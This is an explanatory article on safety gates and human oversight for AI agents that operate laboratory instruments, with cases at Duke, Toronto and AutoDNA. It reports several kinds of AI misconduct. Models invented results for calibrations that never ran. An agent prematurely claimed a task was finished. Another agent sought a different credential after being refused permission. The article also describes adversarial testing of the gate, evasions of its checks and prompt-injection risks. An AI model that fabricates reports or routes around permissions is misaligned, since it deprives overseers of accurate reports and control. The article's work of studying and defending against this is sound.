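The laboratory controls its lasers and electronics with ARTIQ, free software from M-Labs that dozens of research groups use. An ARTIQ experiment is a program, written largely in Python, that can time signals to the nanosecond. A wrong value in the program can damage the apparatus.

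### One script through the gate

Suppose the agent writes a script that scans a laser across a range of frequencies to find the one the calcium ion absorbs. It submits the script through an MCP server, and the gate first examines the code without running it. This syntax check rejects certain patterns, such as using a measurement result to decide which command to send next.

That rule exists because the gate next runs the script in dax.sim, a simulator developed at Duke for testing control software. As Riesebos and Brown explain in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (2022), the simulator replaces each device's driver with a stand-in that records every setting the script requests and the time of each change. The simulator has no ions, so its measurement results depend on values that somebody configured in advance. If a script could branch on a measurement, the simulated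 run might take one branch and the real run another. The agent can still adapt between scripts by reading the results of one before it writes the next.

The gate then compares every operation in the simulated run with the limits the operator has set for each device. Suppose a script starts a signal at 10% of full strength and adds five percentage points on each of 16 passes through a loop. No line contains a large number, but the signal ends at 90%. If the limit is 80%, the gate rejects the script. The microscope server's schema checks, by contrast, apply to the inputs of ready-made tools, not to whole programs.

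If every value is within its limit, the gate issues a token tied to the script's exact contents. The token works once and is invalid if the agent changes the script. The proposed LAP protocol for instruments has a similar token, but the Duke team has built and used theirs. If the agent resubmits an identical script, the gate saves time by issuing a new token based on the saved approval. The operator therefore has to clear saved approvals after tightening a limit, or an old script could run under the old limits.

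If the script has a valid token, ARTIQ runs it on the hardware and returns the results to the agent. An append-only log records every action and authorization decision, so the operator can trace an action back to the original goal, even across many sessions.

The gate doesn't use a language model to make its decision, so planted text that deceives the agent can't also deceive the gate, though it might deceive SciTrace's checks. The gate also makes the same decision about the same script every time, as long as the limits haven't changed.

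A typical simulation check would add roughly a seventh to an experiment's running time, since Riesebos and Brown found that experiments ran on average 6.9 times faster in the simulator than on the hardware. The speedup is much smaller for experiments with many short operations, and one benchmark took longer to simulate than to run.

The team could have avoided this work by putting the limits in the agent's instructions. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared prompt instructions with software enforcement for an agent that can move motors at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source. Using a simulated motor controller, they gave four models 50 scenarios that called for an unsafe movement. The models produced an unsafe command in 15 of 200 trials when the safety rules were only in the prompt, and in none when the server's software enforced the same rules.

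The result of zero violations is unsurprising, because the software blocks exactly what the test counts as a violation. The 15 failures are more informative, because they came from recent models that had just read the rules. Thirteen were moves that were too large or out of range, which software can detect by comparing two numbers.

### What still needs a person

Sensitive actions, such as switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, require a token from a human operator. Without that field, the laboratory would lose all the ions and have to load new ones. Destructive operations on the main ARTIQ controller also need the operator's approval. Everything else can go through automatically.

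The operator therefore sees only a few requests, each with serious consequences. That should make careless approval less likely than if the operator had to approve every call.

The agent can't control some equipment because nobody has automated it. For instance, operators have to realign drifted laser beams, relock the lasers and reload lost ions themselves.

The chamber's oxygen valve is another obvious device to withhold from the agent. The laboratory uses oxygen to turn a calcium ion into the molecule, so an unplanned dose could change the ion the experiment depends on. Leaving a device off the gate's list does not withhold it, because the gate limits only the devices the operator has declared and lets commands to other channels pass. The laboratory would have to disconnect the device from the agent's control system or require the operator's token to use it.

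### What the agent achieved and where it got stuck

The agent built five calibration experiments, each from a short instruction in ordinary language. Operators also supplied facts about the hardware, such as laser alignment and approximate settings.

| Experiment | Purpose | Advice from operators during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions with a laser | None |
| Spectroscopy | Find the laser frequency that the calcium ion absorbs | None |
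| Sideband cooling | Remove nearly all the remaining motion | Take more data, judge the fits more strictly, shorten the sequence |
| Rabi flopping | Find the pulse length that switches the ion's state | None |
| Ramsey interferometry | Measure how long the quantum state lasts | None |

The cooling results look good. In quantum theory, the energy of a trapped ion's vibration changes only in fixed steps, and after cooling, the pair of ions averaged 0.20 and 0.45 steps above the minimum in its two main vibrations along the trap. When the operators asked for a faster cooling sequence, the agent switched to a different method and cut the time from about 80 milliseconds to 19, with similar final temperatures. The team hasn't yet systematically compared the agent's calibrations with those from the laboratory's own software, so it isn't clear whether the agent works as well as the physicists or saves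 them time.

A harder task was to cancel magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply, which disturbs the ion's quantum state. The agent measured the noise with the ion and used a second instrument, a waveform generator, to produce an opposing field. It accessed the generator through another MCP server, under the same authorization system.

Without the correction, the ion's signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds. With it, the quantum state lasted 1,483 ± 73 microseconds. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the mains noise makes the signal collapse and then partly return. The team also got 1,497 microseconds without any correction by starting each measurement at the same point in the mains cycle. The agent's correction therefore only matched a known method, but it cancelled the noise, so the laboratory no longer had to time its measurements to the mains.

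Operators had to help the agent repeatedly. It first adjusted only the overall strength and timing of the opposing field. This helped at first, but progress then stalled because the noise contains several frequencies and each needed its own timing. The agent kept adjusting the same two settings and more than once reported that it was finished. Operators told it which quantity to optimise and how to correct its approach to timing. They also spotted errors in its curve fitting that would have made the quantum state appear to last longer than it did.

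The team later asked the model about the same problems separately, in new conversations, and it answered correctly. The researchers conclude that the agent had the knowledge but didn't recognise when to abandon an approach, perhaps because a long conversation keeps reinforcing the method already in use. That is plausible, but whoever wrote the questions already knew where the problem was, and knowing what to ask may have been the hard part. The conclusion is also based on a single project.

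The team plans to add a supervising agent that tracks the goal and what other agents have tried, but has no access to hardware. The working agents' scripts would still have to pass the gate.

### Attacking the gate

The team also tested the gate on a second system, at the University of Maryland. QLab describes both sites as live trapped-ion experiments, but the Maryland tests used only the control equipment, without signals from trapped ions. The gate makes its decision before anything runs, so the lack of ion signals matters little for testing it, but the agent has calibrated real ions only at Duke.

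The gate's designers had assumed an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around the rules. They dropped this assumption for the test. They produced 1,932 scripts, some by hand and some with a language model, and predicted the outcome of each. About 250 more tests targeted internal parts of the system, such as its handling of tokens.

Nobody could use a token twice, for a different tool or for two calls at once, and nobody could forge or erase log entries. The gate also rejected ordinary commands that exceeded a limit, including those that reached the forbidden value gradually.

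To find out whether the gate obstructs honest work, the researchers included 631 realistic calibration scripts, and the gate approved all of them. If the true rate of false rejections is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 631 independent scripts is $(1-p)^{631}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/631} \approx 0.47\%$$

At 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 0.5%, but only for scripts like those in the test. Many of those scripts probably resembled one another, so the real limit is somewhat higher. They also covered routine procedures such as cooling and spectroscopy, and the checker might reject scripts for new kinds of experiments more often.

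QLab's article calls all the scripts adversarial, although about a third were legitimate. It also reports that the gate blocked every unsafe or disallowed request, but this overstates the result because the same figure caption separately counts approvals that fall in "open residual gaps." The testers were looking for weaknesses, so the kind of weakness they found matters more than the share of attacks that got through, which would be a poor measure of everyday risk.

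The syntax check is still incomplete, the simulation is imperfect, and there is one path by which code can run outside the gate. The team accepts that no syntax check can be complete, because a general-purpose programming language offers too many ways to express the same operation. It plans to replace the list of forbidden patterns with a list of permitted ones. Every script that evaded the check contained something that none of the 631 legitimate scripts did, so the stricter list should rarely interfere with routine calibration, but it would reject some legitimate code that nobody had thought to permit.

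The simulation gap exists partly because Riesebos and Brown built the simulator to help programmers find faults, and deliberately simplified its device models so that it would run quickly. Missing a detail is more serious in an authorization gate than in a software test, because it can let a bad command through. The team plans to improve the device models and to close the path outside the gate, which it has left open for now to keep the agent efficient.

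These gaps matter less for an agent that only makes honest mistakes, because it would be unlikely to stumble on them. But planted text can take over such an agent and make it behave like an attacker, as the AI Now Institute demonstrated with coding agents. A laboratory that lets its agent read strangers' papers and code should therefore plan for how the gate performs against attacks as well as mistakes.

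### Safe for the equipment but not necessarily sensible

The gate protects hardware but doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. A script can keep every device within its limits and still measure the wrong thing. At Duke, the physicists found the agent's curve-fitting errors, which the gate could not have caught because the scripts that collected the data could be safe even though the conclusion was wrong.

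A gate on commands also can't check what the agent later reports about them. Tripathi and colleagues saw models produce full reports on calibrations that had never run, with tables of results and the sizes of files that didn't exist. Their software now withholds an answer if the model tried to call a tool but no tool ran. This prevents one kind of invented result, but a calculation that did run can still be wrong. They point out that some fits report success while returning nearly their starting values.

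Another way to include scientific judgement is to have experts write the procedures and let the agent choose among them. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in Beijing. Each procedure states which settings the agent may change and what counts as an acceptable result. In the usual sequence, the agent moves to the next calibration only if the current one passes. Fixed software checks enforce limits on the instruments, and an experimenter reviews every revision to the procedures.

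The Beijing agent completed more than 850 tasks over 90 days under supervision, a much longer record than the Duke team has published. Guo and colleagues didn't compare it with ordinary operation, so they can't say how much work it saved or how good its decisions were. *PUDA* (2026), a system for self-driving laboratories, has a similar design. Its agents can combine commands into new protocols, but only code that people have reviewed can move the hardware.

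Reviewed procedures suit maintenance, where the physicists already know what a good result looks like. The Duke agent has more freedom to try new things, including things that are not useful. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues give a chemistry agent freedom within limits that an expert approves for a whole campaign.

### Safe-SDL's design for chemistry

The main hazards in the Duke experiment come from the control system's own outputs, such as laser power, so a record of the commands shows most of what could go wrong. In a chemistry laboratory, the danger often comes from how the materials react. An ordinary command to add a reagent may start a reaction that releases more heat than the equipment can remove, so a gate for chemistry would need to simulate the reaction as well as the pump.

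*Safe-SDL*, the framework that introduced the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", proposes a gate of this kind with three main parts. The first is a formal description of the laboratory's operating limits, such as maximum temperatures, chemicals that must be kept apart and areas a robot arm must avoid.

The second part is a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a system may approach a boundary while an experiment is running. For a heated flask with temperature $T$ and a limit of $T_{max}$, a simple barrier function is $h = T_{max} - T$, the remaining margin. The controller enforces

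$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h, \quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{dT}{dt} \le \gamma\,(T_{max} - T)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and $\gamma$ is 0.1 per minute. The flask may then warm by up to 5 °C a minute at 30 °C, but by only 1 °C a minute at 70 °C and not at all at 80 °C. If the agent's command would break this rule, the controller changes it by the smallest amount that makes it safe. The Duke gate can only approve or reject a script before it runs.

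This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the flask and on enough cooling. The rule allows less warming as the flask gets closer to the limit, and none at the limit itself. If the reaction is producing heat faster than the cooler can remove it at the limit, no setting satisfies the inequality. The laboratory has to rule out such reactions beforehand, using the third part, a six-step procedure. The agent submits a request, and software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the operation while monitoring the sensors, and confirms the outcome.

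The simulation and the check against limits closely resemble the Duke gate. Confirming the outcome with sensors is a useful addition, because it could reveal that a pump had failed or a reagent had run out. If something fails, the procedure stops and rolls back. The term comes from databases, where software can reverse an unfinished change. Software can correct an inventory record and release the equipment this way, but it can't remove a reagent that has already been added to a flask.

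The simulation is the hardest part. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that new reactions may need conservative assumptions until someone has measured how much heat they release. But a laboratory looking for new chemistry will often run reactions that nobody has measured. It would have to start with very small quantities or accept that the gate will block many reasonable experiments.

### The evidence for Safe-SDL

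*Safe-SDL*'s evidence is much weaker than its design. The paper reports no test of the complete framework, and a note on the first version says that results from real deployments will come later. It relies partly on benchmarks in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards. Those failures are a good reason to have checks outside the model, but they don't show that the checks in *Safe-SDL* work.

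*Safe-SDL* presents one example as a documented case of preventing a thermal runaway, a reaction that heats itself faster and faster. In its account, an agent proposed adding all of a catalyst at once, and a simulation predicted a dangerous rise in temperature. The safety software rejected the command, and the agent replaced it with slow addition over 30 minutes.

*Safe-SDL* presents this case when discussing a laboratory operating system called UniLabOS, but it is not among the four case studies in *UniLabOS* (2025). Those cover liquid handling, a two-step organic synthesis, battery electrolytes, and equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The last is the closest, because the system changed operating mode to protect a catalyst when sensors detected poor water quality. Since there are no measurements or record of the run, the thermal runaway is best read as an illustration of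 how the design should work.

*Safe-SDL* and UniLabOS also use the abbreviation CRUTD for different things. In *Safe-SDL*, it names the safety procedure and stands for create, read, undergo, test and do. In UniLabOS, it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, the operations for tracking materials. UniLabOS can simulate an operation before running it, and it records a transfer as complete only after the equipment confirms it. These are safeguards, but they aren't evidence that anyone has run *Safe-SDL*'s full procedure.

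*Safe-SDL* also suggests giving a system more autonomy after a history of safe operation, typically hundreds of successful operations. That is weak evidence of safety when an accident could be serious. By the same calculation as for the Duke scripts, 300 operations without an incident would show only that the true incident rate is probably below 1%.

Better evidence for part of the approach comes from Google. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system whose safety checks draw on *Safe-SDL*. VERID keeps a digital model of a real liquid handler, including the volume in each well, and simulates every set of commands before the robot runs it. The tests used food dye and water, so they provide no evidence about dangerous reactions.

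In one test, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the plan because the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then changed the plan to mix the dye with seven tips, leaving the eighth outside the trough, and this version passed the simulation. After the robot ran it, the wells filled by the eighth tip contained much less dye than the others, as if that tip were faulty.

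The agent investigated by repeating the mixing with a different tip left out, and the shortfall moved to that tip. Delley and colleagues explain that mixing had coated the inside of the seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added about 41% to the intended amount. The eighth tip had seemed faulty but was the only one to deliver the right amount. The simulation tracked volumes and positions but not liquid clinging to plastic.

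## A chemistry campaign run within limits approved in advance

The Duke gate approves each script separately. Chemists in Toronto instead had a researcher approve the limits for a whole series of measurements once, then let the agent choose the measurements. Liu and colleagues described the system in November 2026, after an agent had used it to screen ways of making a dye.

The reaction plate had 28 wells. Twenty-four of them tested six oxidants (chemicals that drive the reaction) at four doses each, and the other four were controls. The agent proposed this layout, chemists reviewed it, and people pipetted everything by hand. The agent's main job came afterwards, when it had to decide which wells to measure and interpret the results.

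In each run, called an injection, the measuring instrument separates the contents of a well, then records each component's mass and the light it absorbs. Some mixtures use up the starting material without making much dye, so the agent couldn't rank the mixtures by how much starting material was left. It had to identify the dye in the data and estimate how much there was.

### What the agent could propose

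The agent could read the project's records, search the literature and the web, analyse results and write notes. In an approved campaign, it could also request measurements, repeat failed ones and end the campaign. It could not approve a campaign, open projects its user could not access, run unregistered samples, delete records or edit the log of its own tool calls.

The agent never commanded the instrument itself. It sent requests, which laboratory software checked at four points:

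1. The agent process is ordinary software that runs around the model on the laboratory's server. It checks the request's inputs, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign's limits and the measurement method.
2. The database backend confirms that the request belongs to the researcher's project and that the sample exists. It then records the measurement as submitted, before the request joins the queue.
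3. The device service runs on the computer that controls the instrument. It reserves the instrument, then checks the method against its own list, the length of the queue and the instrument's state.
4. The submission check reads the instrument's status immediately after the launch, to catch a run that failed to start.

If a check fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason.

Both the agent process and the device service check the method, but in Liu and colleagues' description only the agent process checks the injection limit and the list of permitted wells. A program that contacted the device service directly could presumably exceed the injection limit but not run an unapproved method. The bridge in dos Reis and Dravid's microscope framework has a similar weakness. The Toronto agent can run Python, but only in a sandbox, which should prevent its code from reaching the device service.

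### One approval, a switch and two ways to stop

Before a campaign, the agent drafts a plan with limits based on the researcher's message. A card in the project's chat room then shows the objective, the wells the agent may measure, the method and the maximum number of injections. Once the researcher approves the plan, the software checks every later request against these limits without asking the researcher again. If the researcher denies it, the plan remains a draft, which the agent can revise and resubmit.

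The execution switch is separate from this approval. It must be on before the agent can operate by itself, and it also lets the agent run single injections outside a campaign. The researcher can turn it off at any time, and the change takes effect at the agent's next action that would change anything.

A Stop button ends the agent's current turn. The emergency stop also turns off autonomous execution, blocks new requests and prevents new results from triggering the agent until a person releases the stop. Neither control interrupts an injection that has already started. That is reasonable for a short run on a fraction of a microlitre, but it would be a poor rule for a heater or a robot arm.

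After each injection, a background program copies the result into the project and starts a new turn. The agent re-reads the saved records each time instead of relying on the earlier conversation, so a campaign can continue after a restart. Re-reading the records might also help with the problem at Duke, where a long conversation may have kept the agent using a method that had stopped working.

The main argument for approving a whole campaign is that people seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those users probably wanted a different plan, so the figures don't prove that people notice dangerous ones. But if the researcher overlooks a mistake on the card, it applies to every measurement that follows.

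*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a stricter rule for agents that run scientific computing workflows. The user must confirm every workflow the agent submits, even after turning off confirmation for routine commands.

### The campaign on the real instrument

The Toronto agent submitted 31 injections, 11 before the researcher approved the campaign and 20 during it. The team got usable data from 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as possible failed sample transfers. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Under a rule like PegasusAI Studio's, the agent would have waited at the first of those wells until somebody came back.

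The 11 earlier injections, more than a third of the agent's total, didn't count towards the campaign limit on the approval card. They did no harm, but anyone who read only the card would underestimate how much the agent had used the instrument.

Potassium permanganate at its highest dose made the most dye. The best wells of three other oxidants made only 6.8% to 8.2% as much, too close to one another to rank reliably. A separate analysis in the manufacturer's software also ranked potassium permanganate first. Three chemists judged the agent's identification of the dye consistent with the data, and a comparison with a specially made reference sample confirmed it.

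The agent's reading of the data is better supported than any conclusion about the chemistry, because each condition had only one well. The four increasing doses of permanganate gave 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the best result. The drop at the third dose could be real or could come from a mistake in preparing that well, and measuring the same well again wouldn't show which.

### Twelve refusals in 52 minutes

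The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, all in the first 52 minutes.

| Reason | Requests | Refused by | What the refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The execution switch was off | 1 | Agent process | An injection before the researcher had allowed any |
| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 | Agent process | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent process | An endless loop of resubmissions |
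| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process | Spending two injections on one well |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service | Two sets of runs competing for the instrument |
| The queue was full | 1 | Device service | More than 20 runs in the queue |

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main chat room, but most of them weren't requests to use the instrument, so dividing the 12 refusals by 465 doesn't give a useful refusal rate.

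Eleven of the refusals involved duplicate requests or a busy instrument, problems that a person in a hurry might also run into. No request used an unapproved method or exceeded the injection limit, so the campaign did not test those two limits. The refusals are good evidence that the software catches clumsy requests, but very weak evidence that it would stop an agent trying to get past its limits.

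The agent's response to the refused injection is encouraging. It posted the request in the chat room and left the researcher to turn on the switch, whereas the PocketOS agent responded to a missing permission by searching for another credential. The Toronto agent had instructions to treat a refusal as information and correct its request, but it also had no other route to the instrument, which may have mattered just as much.

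### A limit changed outside the approval process

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval process. Liu and colleagues present this as a limitation of their design but don't identify who or what made the edit.

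The change itself was harmless. The researcher had the authority to set the limit, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which did not exceed the original limit. The researcher later asked to retry the two failed wells, which would presumably have needed the higher limit. The agent resubmitted one of them, but the device service rejected it because someone was operating the instrument directly.

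The edit matters because the agent process compares each request with the limit in the record. It accepted 30 although nobody had approved that number on a card, and it would presumably have accepted 300. Keeping the agent within its limits therefore depends on who can write to the record. The model has no tool for changing the limits, but the agent service stores plans and the campaign's ledger in a database it can write to. A flaw in that service, or a stolen database password, might let someone raise a limit unnoticed. Database permissions that let only the approval software change the limits could reduce this risk.

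The edit also makes the campaign harder to audit. An auditor a year later could find an approval for 20 injections and a limit of 30, and would have to work out whether the researcher, the agent or an intruder had changed the number. Liu and colleagues reported the discrepancy themselves, but a laboratory with hundreds of campaigns can't rely on people to remember such changes. Often nobody would check the records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of people who work with coding agents, found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

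Regulators have proposed rules for such changes in drug manufacturing. A draft of *Annex 11* from PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation among medicines inspectors, was open for comments until October 2025, according to the testing and standards organisation NSF. Under the draft, software must record who changed a value, when, and the old and new values, and must prompt the user for the reason. If someone can alter a signed record, the altered record must appear as unsigned. Periodic reviews should also look for unapproved changes.

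These rules are for drug manufacturers, not for a university screening dye reactions, but the signature rule would have solved the problem in Toronto. Changing 20 to 30 would have cancelled the approval, and the agent would have had to wait for a new one. The Duke gate already handles edited scripts this way.

An amendment button would be an even simpler improvement, since the edit bypassed the approval process only because that process had no way to change the limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Codex, can already ask the user for specific additional permissions. A similar card in Toronto could show the old and new limits together. But the agent would have to ask rarely, or the researcher would soon be approving a stream of prompts again.

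### Replaying the measurements

Because the physical campaign measured every well, it also couldn't test how good the agent is at choosing which wells to measure. The agent could decide the order and which wells to repeat, but it couldn't skip any. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the agent again with a simulated instrument, which returned the stored result for whichever well the agent selected. This rerun involved no new reactions or measurements.

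They ran 23 of these campaigns with limits of 1 to 28 injections. With a limit of one or two, the agent never found the best well. With four, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it succeeded in all 14. It never named an unmeasured condition as the best, whereas Tripathi and colleagues saw models report on calibrations that had never run.

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. In a random order of $n$ wells, the best one is equally likely to be in any position, so its average position is

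$$\frac{n+1}{2} = \frac{28+1}{2} = 14.5$$

The simulation assumed 15 minutes per injection, so the agent's lead amounts to nearly two hours of instrument time. In campaigns with limits of 8 to 24 injections, the agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes in total.

Random order is easy to beat, however. It includes the four controls, which no chemist would expect to win, and leaving them out lowers the average to 12.5 injections. On this plate, measuring the highest dose of each oxidant first would have found the winner within six injections, although nobody could have known that beforehand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random selection isn't a fair comparison with informed strategies, and they left tests against fixed schedules and standard optimisation software for later work.

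The number of campaigns is also small. All three campaigns with a limit of eight succeeded, but the true success rate at that limit could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. All the campaigns used the same plate and the same model, Claude Opus 5.

In the only campaign with a limit of 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until the 21st. The agent may search less selectively when it has plenty of injections, though one run isn't enough to establish that. If it does, the limit affects its scientific choices as well as its use of the instrument, which is another reason for a person to approve any change to the limit.

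### Stops and attacks that nobody tested

Liu and colleagues don't report testing the agent against an attacker. The agent reads web pages, papers and sample notes, any of which could contain planted text. If this text misled the agent during an approved campaign, the checks should still block an unapproved method, but they wouldn't stop the agent from wasting injections on uninformative wells or naming the wrong oxidant as the best. The agent can also read private project data and send search terms to outside services, so it appears to meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta.

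An attacker might also target the approval card, because the agent drafts it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries. The Toronto card is less vulnerable to this than a plan written entirely in prose because it lists the exact wells, method and number of injections that the software will enforce, but a researcher who read only the objective could still miss a wrong value.

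Nobody used the Stop button or the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so their behaviour in real operation is unknown. The team also hasn't tested a campaign that pauses when a predefined problem occurs and waits for a person to decide how to proceed. An automatic pause is probably more important than either button for an agent that works alone for eight hours, because there may be nobody in the room to press one.

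The four checks don't assess chemical hazards. This mattered little in Toronto because people had prepared the reactions, which had finished before the agent measured them. Liu and colleagues next want the agent to choose new reactions for an operator or approved equipment to prepare. They suggest that a separate chemical-safety agent could assess the hazards before a researcher approves the limits. Capping the number of reactions, as injections are capped to avoid wasting too much instrument time, wouldn't make any one reaction safe.

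## AutoDNA and the screening of experiments that users request

The chemists who used the Toronto agent had reviewed the reaction plate and knew what was in every well. AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is also meant for people who couldn't do the experiment themselves. A user describes what they want in ordinary language, and several agents design the experiment, write the instrument code and run it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) described the system in a preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*. A *China Science Daily* article, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), dates the final paper in *Nature* to 4 November 2026.

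### How a request becomes an experiment

In the preprint, six agents built on language models divide the work.

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Experiment planner | Designs the procedure and decides whether the result is good enough |
| Literature researcher | Finds published methods |
| Reagent manager | Checks which reagents the laboratory has |
| Hypothesis proposer | Suggests why a result fell short |
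| Program developer | Turns the procedure into instrument code |
| Hardware executor and validator | Schedules and runs the code, then reports the results |

The planner drops any procedure that needs a reagent the laboratory doesn't have. This is the only point in the preprint where an agent rejects a plan before any code is written, and it does so because supplies are missing rather than because the procedure is dangerous.

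The program developer learns about each instrument from its manual, which describes every function as an "atomic service", a piece of Python with an explanation in ordinary language. A thermal cycler, which holds samples at set temperatures, has separate services for setting the temperature and starting the reaction. The agent wrote working code for the robotic arm, the pipettes and the measuring instruments when it had these descriptions, but without them it wrote only an outline that no instrument could run.

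If a result is poor, the planner writes a new procedure and the cycle repeats. One request can therefore lead to several different experiments, and the user approves none of them individually.

### What AutoDNA has done

The simplest demonstration was a test for particular genetic sequences. AutoDNA and a person working manually agreed on which of eight samples were positive.

In a harder task, the agents improved a method of making DNA with enzymes, which adds one letter of the sequence at a time. Over several rounds they changed the washing solution and raised some concentrations, and the share of strands that gained the right letter at each step rose from 93% to 98%. They then tried to speed up the reaction, saw the yield fall slightly and stopped. When AutoDNA made a strand of eight letters this way, the average yield per step was 97.7%. If every step has yield $y$, the share of complete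 strands after $n$ steps is

$$Y = y^n$$

For eight letters, this gives an overall yield of $0.977^8 \approx 83\%$, which matches the preprint's figure. The overall yield would be about 10% for 100 letters and almost zero for a gene of 1,000 letters. Wu and colleagues report that the yield per step is comparable to what human experts have achieved, so this limit comes more from the chemistry than from the agents.

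The longest demonstration stored a 46-byte quotation attributed to Stephen Hawking in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back correctly. In the preprint, this took 162.9 hours (nearly a week) and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments. The final paper reports 11,382 hardware operations for the storage experiment. The run was a demanding test of whether agents can keep many instruments working together.

The final paper also includes a medical example in which AutoDNA detected a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). One correct detection is encouraging, but it is too little to estimate how often the system would miss a mutation.

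### What people did, and what the paper doesn't show about novices

EconoTimes describes the human involvement as maintenance, such as restocking reagents and labware. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. These additional jobs need expertise, even if the person requesting the experiment has none.

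All the demonstrations used nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), not cells or animals. Working with living material would be considerably harder for the robots. *Safe-SDL* points out that an instruction such as "maintain sterile technique" covers many separate practices, including cleaning surfaces and handling tools properly, and somebody has to spell out each one for a robot.

Turner points out that the AutoDNA paper neither shows that novices can do dangerous biological work nor measures how much help a novice might get. One of the paper's examples, a request for a genetic test, came from someone who knew the subject, since it specified the amplification method, the interval between measurements and the signal level that counts as positive. The request to store a quotation needed no such knowledge, but it was harmless.

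Planning for novices is still reasonable because Wu and colleagues want to offer the platform to more non-experts. Automation can replace some of the practical skill people normally learn at the bench. Turner argues that this could open up useful research but also lower barriers to risky work.

### A correct run of the wrong experiment

Like the Duke gate, AutoDNA simulates its instrument code before running it. Turner gives the example of code that tries to measure a sample before it is in the instrument. The preprint describes a similar mistake, in which the code left out a transfer, so the thermal cycler and the fluorometer would have processed empty wells. The program developer found the mistake by rereading the instrument descriptions.

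A simulation like this tracks tubes, volumes and the state of each machine. Its result does not depend on what a strand of DNA encodes, because the pipette makes the same movements for a harmless strand as for a hazardous one. The simulation will therefore pass correctly written code even when a user has requested something the laboratory should never make.

In a commentary in *Nature*, quoted by Turner, James Zou writes that "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety means that the equipment does what the plan requires without damage or injury. Biosecurity means preventing people from misusing biological materials and methods. A third term, biosafety, means protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure, for example with air filters and sealed cabinets.

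*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "operational closure" to mean that a system carries out the experiment that was intended. Better operational closure helps an honest user, but it also removes mistakes that might have spoiled a malicious user's experiment. Improving the simulator therefore does not improve biosecurity and could make the consequences of a bad request worse.

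The models inside AutoDNA might refuse such a request by themselves, but models don't reliably keep their refusals inside science agents.

### Lucks's criticism and Chen's reply

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks told Heidi Ledford of *Nature*, as quoted by Turner, that once AutoDNA's work is under way "you're not in the loop" and have no way to follow it.

The storage run in the preprint supports this, averaging one hardware step every 63 seconds for almost a week, including nights. Nobody could follow that closely, and asking someone to approve each step would produce thousands of prompts, which people tend to accept without reading. Human oversight of such a system has to consist of a few decisions at the points where they matter most.

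Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps at which a person authorizes the work and ways to monitor and pause an experiment in progress. Chen concedes most of Lucks's point by saying that the laboratory would need these additional safeguards. How well they would work depends on details that Chen did not give.

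The most important detail is who gives the authorization. If the user gives it, the step has the same weakness as ChemCrow's request for permission, which a malicious user can approve. To avoid this, a biosafety officer or another qualified person would have to approve sensitive requests.

Pausing an experiment can also do harm, because an enzyme keeps working in its tube after the robot stops, and the paused experiment may occupy a machine that other users are waiting for. A pause button for a supervisor seems feasible, since AutoDNA's software can already pause a program when two experiments need the same instrument, but a supervisor who knows that a pause will ruin three people's samples may hesitate to use it. Each procedure could mark the stages where stopping does no harm, and the laboratory could put its authorization steps there.

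### Screening an experiment before it runs

Zou's main recommendation is to screen experiments before anyone conducts them. A screen assesses what the experiment would produce and whether the user should have it, then approves the request, refuses it or sends it to a person.

Screening only the user's original request may not be enough, because the request may be too vague and the planner may later change the procedure several times. The literature researcher also reads outside material, so planted text could in principle alter a plan after an honest request had passed screening. Screening the final procedure, and screening it again after each revision, would avoid these problems. Each approval would also have to apply to one exact version of the procedure, as the Duke laboratory's tokens do.

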